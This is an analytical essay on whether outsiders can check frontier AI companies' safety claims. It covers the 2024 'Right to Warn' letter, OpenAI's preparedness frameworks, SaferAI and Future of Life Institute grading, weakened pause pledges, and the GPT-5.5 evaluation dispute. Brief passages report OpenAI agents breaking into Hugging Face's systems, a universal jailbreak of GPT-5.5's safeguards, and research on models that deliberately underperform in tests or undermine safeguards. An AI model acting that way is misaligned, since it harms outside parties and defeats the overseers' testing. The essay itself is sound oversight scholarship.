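# Whether outsiders can assess AI companies' "scientific approach" to risk, and what rigorous internal debate requires

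## The claim of a scientific approach and how it could be tested

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before they release a model, they test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it might evade the control of the people running it. The same company usually designs the test, sets the passing score, runs the model and decides how to respond to the result. Governments, researchers and the public learn little beyond what the company publishes. The company's own employees are best placed to spot a weak test or a hasty release because they see far more than outsiders do, but they also risk far more by speaking up.

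OpenAI calls its approach to these risks scientific. The word raises expectations, since people trust scientific results partly because strangers can check them and rivals have reasons to attack them. In the summer of 2024, a public dispute arose over whether anything similar holds for an AI company's claims about risk.

### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 4 June 2024, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. The four who were still at OpenAI all signed anonymously. In a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald, Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation.

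The signatories' argument starts from who knows what. AI companies hold a great deal of unpublished information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. They have only weak obligations to share it with governments, none to share it with civil society, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. That leaves employees among the few people who could hold a company to account. But confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself, and ordinary whistleblower law protects reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks in question break no law. The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

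1. to drop agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and not to punish such criticism by touching an employee's vested equity;
2. to set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation;
3. to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also take their concerns to the public as long as they protect trade secrets;
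4. not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risk after other routes have failed.

They accepted that staff should try the anonymous route first, once an adequate one exists.

OpenAI answered the same day, and Android Authority's *AI insiders call for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024) carried the fullest text of its statement. A spokesperson wrote that the company was proud of its record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk". The company agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial given the significance of this technology" and said it would keep engaging with governments, civil society and other communities. It also said employees had "avenues", namely an anonymous integrity hotline and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's own safety leaders.

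The signatories got much of what they wanted on non-disparagement. Vox had reported in May that departing employees who refused to sign such a clause risked losing their vested equity, which was worth about $1.7 million in Kokotajlo's case. OpenAI now confirmed that it had released former employees from the clause and removed it from its standard paperwork. The signatories got about half of what they wanted on anonymous reporting, since the hotline and the committee are both inside the company and the letter had asked for regulators and an independent body as well. The letter also asked for staff to be able to criticize the company openly, but OpenAI promised debate with governments and civil society instead. A company could keep that promise as worded by attending hearings and summits, without any of its own researchers ever contesting a test result in front of the people who decide. A hotline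 does not fill that gap, because it lets a person report a worry but doesn't oblige anyone to answer it. OpenAI fairly pointed out that careless disclosure could help "bad actors", which the signatories had partly conceded by exempting trade secrets.

The company gave the same statement in August 2024, when *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that only about sixteen of some thirty people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work) remained. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about risk. This is one former employee's account, and he could not speak to everyone's reasons for leaving. But his more general point does not depend on inside knowledge. He said that what people in a company consider reasonable depends on what the majority thinks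 and on their incentives, so it is no surprise when an AI company concludes that humanity would do well if it won the race. If he is right, agreement among a company's staff is weak evidence for its conclusions unless people who disagree can say so and remain at the company.

### What OpenAI has said the approach consists of

OpenAI had used this language for at least six months before the letter. On 6 December 2023 Aleksander Mądry, then head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies catastrophic risk, gave a written statement to a US Senate forum (Mądry, 2023, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*). The first principle he listed was "to be driven by facts and science". This meant testing models for dangerous capabilities and forecasting how those capabilities would grow, so that discussion could move from hypothetical scenarios to measurements. He named four areas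 to start with: persuasion tailored to individuals; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and models acting autonomously. A separate effort would look for risks nobody had yet thought of. Thresholds would trigger changes in security, development and release, and an internal advisory body would inform the decisions.

Twelve days later OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) described its rules. OpenAI would score each type of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. It would release only models that scored medium or below, and would stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical. The chief executive would decide, and the board could overrule him. Mądry's team then had four members.

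In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team working on the control of superhuman AI, resigned and complained that safety had taken a back seat to products. In the response reprinted in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, the two executives wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for the path to AGI and that empirical understanding could help inform the way forward.

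OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives the most developed account. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system's behaviour match human intentions and values.) Its central claim is that OpenAI treats safety "as a science, learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". Iterative deployment means releasing a series of gradually more capable models and studying what happens. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden break, which is why it at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now expected a continuous series of systems, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so that release "aids rather than opposes safety". The company also committed to "standardizable measurement, open-minded experimentation, and testing", and said it was open to being wrong.

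OpenAI has continued to use this vocabulary. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described its framework as grounded in "science-driven assessments", and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists advancing the science of managing severe risks among the older document's purposes. Across all these texts, "science" mostly means measurement. Measurement is a real commitment and a better one than reassurance, but a laboratory can measure a great deal and still fool itself. OpenAI's account gives much less space to the parts of science that guard against this (outside checking, rivals, published failures) than to measurement.

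### Uncertainty as a reason to carry on

William Saunders, one of the signatories, told the New York Times that he had not signed up for an attitude of putting things into the world and fixing them afterwards. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* makes that complaint more fully. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from superintelligent AI, published it in a series whose pieces represent their individual authors' views, not the institute's.

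Its author accepts that the future of AI is uncertain but draws the opposite conclusion to OpenAI's, that uncertainty is a reason to wait if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. In the author's view, learning by deployment implies that the only evidence worth having comes from building ever more capable models. This misrepresents science, because scientists also make predictions from what they already know. The author argues that human history provides good evidence that more intelligent minds gain power over less intelligent ones, and that nobody is obliged "by scientific honor" to run an experiment that would probably kill the experimenters. The author compares OpenAI's stance to a 1954 tobacco industry advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement, both of which claimed that the science was unsettled.

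The essay also argues that OpenAI, not its critics, bears the burden of proof. OpenAI expects more capable AI to help align the AI that comes after it, but concedes that this is "not yet proven". In the author's view, a company that builds something it cannot yet control, and that it thinks might end humanity, has to show that it will not.

The advertising comparison seems to deserve less weight than the rest. Tobacco firms played down the harm, whereas *Hello World*, the opening post of OpenAI's alignment research blog, calls the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic". The charge about the burden of proof is harder to answer.

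The best answer is that evidence can also stop work. A developer that has said in advance which result would make it halt is not using uncertainty as a licence to proceed, and the 2023 framework contained such a rule. There were examples by late 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. It also reports that the company had paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, went further. According to the summary in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, it says that progress past successive capability thresholds should require a demonstration that safeguards suffice. At least on paper, this puts the burden of proof where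 the MIRI essay argued it should be. Observation also supplies details that general principles cannot. The principle that smarter minds tend to win, for example, cannot be used to predict which model, after which training, will deceive its testers.

OpenAI's own documents show the limit of this answer. The company tightened its rules after July 2026, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evidence that stopped work thus came from an accident that harmed an outsider. Engineers have always learned from accidents, but they can do so only if someone survives. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI chose to track capabilities whose harms would be severe and "instantaneous or irremediable". Nobody can study such harms by releasing a model and watching, so tests before release have to provide the evidence. The framework also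 requires the risks it tracks to be measurable. OpenAI put dangers it cannot yet measure well, such as a model that deliberately underperforms in tests or undermines its safeguards, into a separate category for research. These dangers are close to what worries the MIRI author most. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether tests on today's models can reveal a danger before it is real. That depends on how good the tests are, which people can examine.

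### Six criteria

Philosophers have not agreed on what makes an activity scientific, but some requirements recur in the philosophy of science or in researchers' working habits. Six of them give an outsider something definite to look for in a developer's claims.

1. The developer states what would refute its claim. Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a scientific theory has to forbid something, so that an observation could show it to be false. Example: "this model gives a novice no meaningful help with a pathogen" becomes testable once the developer says how large a difference in a trial would count as meaningful.

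2. The developer fixes the threshold and the method before it sees the result. This is the idea behind preregistration. Since 2005 leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol patients, so that nobody can choose the measure of success afterwards. Example: a company names the score on a hacking test that calls for stronger safeguards, and leaves it alone when a model passes it.

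3. Others can see enough to check. Science relies on replication, and replication needs methods in the open. When a large team of psychologists repeated 100 published experiments in 2015, about a third of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, against nearly all of the originals. Example: a developer publishes how many attempts the model had at each task and which tools it could use.

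4. The checker does not depend on the outcome. The sociologist Robert Merton, in an essay of 1942 on the norms of science, called this disinterestedness. Example: an evaluator receives the same fee, and keeps the same right to publish, whether the model passes or fails.

5. The developer records its errors and changes its practice. Popper thought that knowledge grows mainly through the correction of mistakes, and journals print corrections and retractions for the same reason. Example: a company finds a fault in its scoring software, publishes the new score and reopens the decision that rested on the old one.

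6. Objectors get a hearing and an answer. Merton's name for this was organised scepticism, and peer review is its everyday form, since an author has to reply to the referees. Example: a researcher who thinks a test too easy files a written objection and receives a written reply before the release.

Inside a company, the last of these usually requires a dissent procedure, a formal way for staff to object to a decision and receive a mandatory answer. It also requires some protection for staff who use the procedure, an issue that arose again when OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers.

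A developer can meet each criterion to a different degree, and doing well on one does not make up for doing badly on another. OpenAI's first framework did fairly well at stating what would count against a model and at fixing the consequences in advance. The 2025 revision loosened this a little by allowing OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it does not meaningfully raise the overall danger. The plan Mądry described in 2023 kept the testing, the reports and the advisory body within the company, so it offered little independent checking. The 2025 account adds external review and work with the American and British government institutes that test AI models. It ends by inviting comment from people who disagree with OpenAI, with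 no mention of a way for staff to raise disagreements.

Openness also carries a risk that most sciences do not face. A full description of how an AI model was tested for its ability to help make biological weapons might help someone make them. A company can therefore properly request redaction, the removal of passages from a report before publication. But redaction can also hide something embarrassing, and readers who see only the gap cannot tell why the passage was removed.

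### Procedure, conclusion and decision

A dispute over whether a developer "acted responsibly" usually involves three separate questions. Would the procedure probably have revealed a danger if there was one? Is the developer's conclusion about how safe the model is true? And was the decision acceptable, given the risk and the benefits?

Sound methods don't guarantee a correct conclusion or an acceptable decision. A careful trial with forty volunteers may miss a real effect. A team that skips its tests may release a harmless model by luck, so a year without incident after a release is poor evidence that anyone did the work properly. Experiments also can't settle how much risk is too much. A developer could use excellent methods to estimate correctly that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand, and still do wrong by going ahead, since the people who would suffer may share in none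 of the profit and have had no say in the decision.

OpenAI's statements mix these questions. Mądry told the Senate forum that the company's safety work should be driven by science, and also that it should weigh benefits along with risks in the interest of humanity. The second aim is a value judgement, and calling the whole approach scientific gives that judgement a scientific authority it does not have. The clause about less careful rivals has a similar problem, because a competitor's release does not make OpenAI's own model any safer, though it may change whether holding back still does any good. The company's formal structure is clearer than its language. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the outcome. An outsider can therefore ask separately what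 the advisers found and what the leaders did with it.

Critics also conflate these questions. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) credited OpenAI with pioneering parts of the testing for dangerous capabilities, but criticized its procedure, telling the Senate that it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He also said that the company might miss important capabilities in future systems, which is a forecast about its conclusions, and that he had resigned because he no longer trusted it to make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. Each claim needs its own evidence, since one can accept the first and doubt the others. The compulsory third-party testing he proposed, before and after release, would mainly check whether the company's conclusions are true.

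### The documents and the levels of access

Developers publish four main kinds of document about risk. A safety framework is a policy that names the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework now has two, High and Critical. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists what such policies share, including conditions for halting development, rules on when to test, and the intention to test in a way that does not underestimate the model's abilities. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports its tests and safeguards. Readers can use the two documents to compare what a company promised with what it did,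 but only as far as the results it chose to publish allow.

The other two documents set out reasoning. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. The structure is useful to outsiders because they can challenge a particular step. OpenAI took up the idea in 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said in September that earlier frameworks had dealt mainly with the release of finished models and that the company now wrote safety cases before major runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make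 training AI models safer in three key ways* quotes OpenAI calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledging how hard it is to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

Reading is one way to check a claim, and testing the model is another. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its practices, and how much it can find out depends on what the developer lets it touch. If it gets nothing before release, it has to test the commercial product, whose filters may mask what the underlying model can do, and any danger it finds is already on the market. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort the better arrangements into three levels:

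| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information about the model | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send it queries and read the outputs | Minimal | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word it writes | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3, white-box | Also inspect the internals in full and retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or releases that hang on the test result |

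Even black-box access sometimes includes the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers, which can help an evaluator tell whether the model cannot do a task or is declining to. Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability or to overstate one. It brings a risk of leaks, which Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. Evaluators also need enough time, but they have tended to get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

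These levels describe access to a model and to technical information about it, so they mainly help outsiders judge whether a conclusion is true. Judging whether the procedure was sound often requires internal records and interviews with staff. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI staff believed contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that he had heard it did so without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. A Microsoft spokesperson disputed this in the same article, saying that the tests had used no OpenAI models. Even the fullest access to GPT-4 would not have helped readers tell who was right, but the board's minutes or an hour with its members would have. Embedded evaluators have this kind of access because they work within a company and can see its internal systems and records and talk to its staff. OpenAI's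 *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's first four embedded evaluators in November 2026.

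## Grading the published safety frameworks

Outsiders without special access can start with the safety frameworks, which anyone can read. Around a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised governments they would publish such frameworks. By early 2026, twelve had done so, while six others, including the French company Mistral, had not.

### How a framework gets its score

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, has done the most detailed grading. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall under four headings, and each heading counts for a quarter of the total:

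- risk identification: which dangers the company looks for, and how it thinks they could lead to harm;
- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that a model has reached the limit;
- risk treatment: the safeguards, and the evidence that they work;
- risk governance: who decides, who advises and who checks.

Each criterion has a checklist and a score of 0% (the framework never mentions the matter), 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two more reviewed the scores. They published the relevant quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with a score can see exactly where.

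Risk modelling means setting out step by step how an AI model could cause harm, for example by listing the stages of making a weapon and asking which ones the model would make easier. It makes up 40% of the mark for risk identification and has three parts.

| Part of the risk-modelling score | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes risk models for every danger it tracks | 40% | 25% | 25% |
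| Explains a sound method for building them | 40% | 21.25% | 8.5% |
| Has third parties validate them | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| Weighted total, rounded | | 29% | 13% |

Anthropic's total is 0.4 × 25 plus 0.4 × 21.25 plus 0.2 × 50, or 28.5. Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere all score zero for third-party validation. The highest mark for this is 50%, which Anthropic shares with xAI and the Emirati company G42. Anthropic's mark looks generous, because the passage that Stelling and colleagues quote concerns audits of the company's security, which Anthropic "expects" to include independent validation of its threat modelling. They note that this does not extend to the company's main areas of risk.

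Third-party validation counts for 2% of the total score (20% of 40% of a quarter), so Google DeepMind would have gained only one percentage point overall by matching Anthropic on it. A promise not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators counts for less than 0.2%, and all twelve companies score zero on it. The two criteria closest to internal debate are whether staff can safely speak up and whether anyone has the job of challenging management, and each counts for less than 1%. OpenAI gets 25% on speaking up because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but does not promise to protect staff from retaliation, while Anthropic and G42 get 90%. The weights reflect the researchers' judgement of what matters. For readers who care mainly about independent checking or dissent, the scores on these criteria are much more useful than the totals.

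### What the scores show

The totals range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a framework matching the highest-scoring company on each criterion would score 54%.

| Heading | Median | Best company | Copying the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
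| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The last column is more informative than the ranking. Between them, the companies have already written down most of what good governance requires, such as a board committee for risk or a yearly external audit, so the low median for governance suggests that they have chosen not to copy each other. Risk analysis may be a harder problem. Even the best parts of every framework combined score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well for AI. It therefore seems fairer to criticize a company for a low governance mark than for a low analysis mark.

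Almost all the frameworks are weak in three areas. Nine of the twelve score zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and the other three score at most 10%. Measures against losing control of an AI system have a median score of 6%. No company says what probability of disaster it would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not say whether a one in a hundred or a one in a million chance of that would be too high.

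Companies can set precise risk thresholds. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is a generational improvement in models, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Someone with the right records could tell roughly whether this had happened, though people could argue about what counts as a generation. But eight of the twelve companies score 10% or less on such numerical thresholds, and rely on phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help would be meaningful.

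The graders have a conflict of interest of their own, which they disclose. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

### Where other graders agree and differ

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader, grading nine companies in six areas, from safety frameworks to the harm their products already do. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and asked seven outside experts to assign the grades. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey about things they seldom publish, including their whistleblowing policies and financial ties to outside testers. Five replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai.

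The survey reveals facts that a reader of the frameworks would miss, but the companies write the answers themselves. The institute says it cannot verify their claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Its grades are also harder to retrace than SaferAI's, because the experts weigh the evidence within each area as they see fit, and the institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

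The two sets of results look similar for the top-ranked companies. Anthropic gets a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral fail. Both groups of graders criticize the lack of numerical thresholds and independent audits. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent assessments would be, because the institute did its own grading of safety frameworks but used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence.

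The graders' disagreements are more useful. SaferAI scores Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind, while the institute's panel scores it lower, both overall and on frameworks alone. Stelling and colleagues explain that they count only explicit commitments. Meta's framework describes in some detail how an attack might unfold, whereas Google DeepMind's says that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Graders who also consider research output and system cards rate Google DeepMind more favourably.

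The Future of Life Institute's grades for the Chinese companies are odder. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no published safety framework, and the institute explains all three ratings in the same words, as largely a reflection of Chinese regulation. Yet it gives Z.ai and Alibaba a D- for safety frameworks and DeepSeek an F. SaferAI avoided this problem by leaving out companies that have no framework.

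Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose third edition came out in December 2025, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them, including training data and computing power. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers changed some of the indicators in between. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. IBM's score shows that a company can be very open about its training data, but it does not settle whether readers could check a claim that a model is safe, because they would need the tests and the reasoning to do that.

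### Wording and conduct

These grades are based on what companies write, so a careless company with a good drafter would outscore a careful company with a thin document. Stelling and colleagues accept this objection. They also point out that their criteria measure whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good. A company earns marks for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything, and for promising an audit even if the auditor is incompetent.

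There are signs that the problem is real. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the company with the best score is outside the five that lead in model capabilities. These companies, which include Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, may have better ideas. They may also find it easier to make ambitious promises, since their models are less likely to reach the point where those promises would restrict them.

Nobody can check a company's conduct against a vague promise. If a framework says that the company "may consider" pausing, then pausing and carrying on are both consistent with it. xAI's framework, by contrast, specifically committed the company to sharing its test results, so outsiders noticed when it released its model Grok 4 without a system card in July 2025.

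I think the reply rebuts the claim that grading is pointless, since a low score shows that outsiders have little to hold the company to. But a high score isn't evidence of good conduct. It shows only that outsiders would know what to look for, and they would still have to check what the company does.

### Commitments that change

A written threshold helps outsiders only if it stays unchanged until a model reaches it. Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both loosened the wording in several places.

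Google DeepMind's earlier framework set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, defined as "substantially accelerating" progress compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024, for example by doubling it. The later version kept the phrase "substantially accelerating" but compared progress with "historical rates" and dropped the example. It merged two thresholds for cyberattacks, which had included numerical benchmarks, into one definition, and replaced three named internal councils with an "appropriate governance function". It also allowed the company to justify a release on the grounds that its model adds little risk beyond that of models competitors have already released.

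xAI's draft safety framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds and committed the company to having outsiders attack its safeguards. The final version, released in August, contained neither. Grok 4 came out between the two versions and exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

Companies can have good reasons for such changes. They may have learned that a threshold was badly placed, or simplified the public text while tightening their internal rules. But neither company explained these changes clearly, so readers cannot tell whether a threshold was removed because the company learned something or because it weakened its commitment.

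Anthropic made the most important change, and explained it, when it dropped its unilateral pledge to pause from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original policy, which defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between September 2023 and February 2026, the last of which is version 3.0. Anthropic no longer promises to stop if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, and it now puts more weight on published safety plans and risk reports.

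The company's main reason is a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do, so a company that slows down alone falls behind while the others carry on. Another argument is that overly rigid commitments can distort the assessment of risk, a view for which Stelling and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who defended the new version when it came out. This is plausible, because if one alarming test result would oblige a company to halt its main project, everyone involved has a motive to find the result less alarming.

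Anthropic does not consider the old policy a failure. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it says that the stricter safeguards it had planned for more capable models proved feasible, and that it has applied them since May 2025. It adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. That second claim should worry Anthropic's supporters as much as it reassures them, because companies that adopt a commitment after a rival does may also drop it if the rival does.

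The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing what competitors do. Its reviewers described a "moving goalpost" and want Anthropic to reverse the change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the documents, because withdrawing a promise to stop is bad in that it leaves a company free to release an unsafe system, but it is not a plan to release one.

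The new policy leaves outsiders worse off, though the collective action argument may well be right about what a lone pause would achieve. Under the old policy, outsiders could in principle have caught Anthropic breaking its word by showing that it had passed a capability level without the safeguards and had not stopped. Now they would also have to show that Anthropic had a significant lead at the time, which the company itself judges. Anthropic deserves credit for changing its policy openly and giving reasons, which Google DeepMind and xAI largely failed to do. Its openness makes the change easier to dispute, but Anthropic has still dropped the original commitment.

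By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development if rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Because this promise depends on what rivals do, a company cannot break it by itself. The Future of Life Institute points out that nobody has said what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

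### Who judged GPT-5.5

Even a framework that never changes needs someone to apply it. OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 prompted an argument over who that should be. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an editorial by Shakeel Hashim in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, gives the critics' case.

The UK's AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it the most capable model in the world at individual hacking tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic had withheld Mythos, a model of similar ability, from the general public. OpenAI chose to release GPT-5.5 with safeguards that would make it refuse dangerous requests from anyone the company had not vetted.

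The government institute also tested these safeguards. After six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, a way of wording prompts that gets past the safeguards for all types of request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that outside testers it had engaged found the final version blocked every verified serious jailbreak for cyberattacks. The institute could not verify the final version itself.

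Hashim objects that the public has only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5's repaired safeguards will hold, and that OpenAI doesn't have to act on any evaluator's findings. He compares this to a company "grading its own homework" and thinks it unacceptable for any developer, including Anthropic. He does not claim that GPT-5.5 is dangerous, and he allows that the safeguards may hold.

The framework scores help to explain why the argument could not be settled. OpenAI scored 75%, the highest of the twelve companies, for describing what its safeguards against misuse should achieve. It scored only 10% for quantifying those goals, and no company did better. Stelling and colleagues suggest figures such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. OpenAI's framework contains no such figure, so there was no standard for judging whether the discovery of a universal jailbreak in six hours meant the safeguards had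 failed. The framework is consistent both with calling the result alarming and with calling six expert hours a respectable defence. OpenAI also scored only 25% for letting third parties verify these safeguards, because the framework leaves that to the company's discretion.

A published number would have let the British institute say whether the version it tested met OpenAI's own standard, and would have made it harder to release the repaired version without a second test. It would not have shown whether the release was wise.

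### What the law now requires

Until recently, a company could withdraw its framework without breaking any law. Two jurisdictions have changed that, and Stelling and colleagues summarise the rules.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it remains legally unclear what counts as one.

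The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework and sets criteria for its contents. The main reader is therefore a regulator. California requires companies to publish their frameworks, but it demands less of the content and leaves them much freedom over how precise to be.

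Legal duties seem to produce longer documents. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But readers now have to check which document a promise is in. For example, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

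The California fine also makes precise commitments riskier for companies, when vagueness is already the main weakness of their frameworks. A company can violate a promise to halt at a stated test score, but it can hardly violate a promise to take "appropriate" measures. Minimum criteria like Europe's could counter this by preventing companies from lowering their legal risk just by saying less. Their effect depends on how strictly the AI Office reviews the documents companies submit, and the public may not see enough of those documents to judge that.

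## Biological risk claims and an independent trial

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. Few safety frameworks put a number on "meaningful uplift", but researchers can measure uplift by giving one group a model and the internet and another only the internet, then comparing how many in each group succeed. In the summer of 2025, a team outside the AI companies did this for laboratory biology. It used models of the generation that OpenAI and Anthropic were then placing under special safeguards because neither company was confident that the models would not help a novice make a biological weapon.

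### How OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent as High

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk. OpenAI gives a model that rating if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) sets out the evidence, starting with sets of questions on which human experts had also been scored.

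| Question set | Human score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on failed virology experiments | 40% on average | Every model scored higher, including the older GPT-4o |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory instructions | 42% for the median of 19 PhD scientists, 54% for their consensus | Every model scored lower |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the consensus | Every model beat 63% and none beat 80% |

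GPT-4o had passed the human average on the virology questions without OpenAI classing it as High, so readers can learn little about ChatGPT agent from its passing the same mark. On the second set, OpenAI had previously published a score of 43% for its model o3, just above the median scientist, and later lowered it after further work to exclude answers that the model could look up. OpenAI disclosed this correction, as a scientific approach requires, but the correction also shows how small the margins were.

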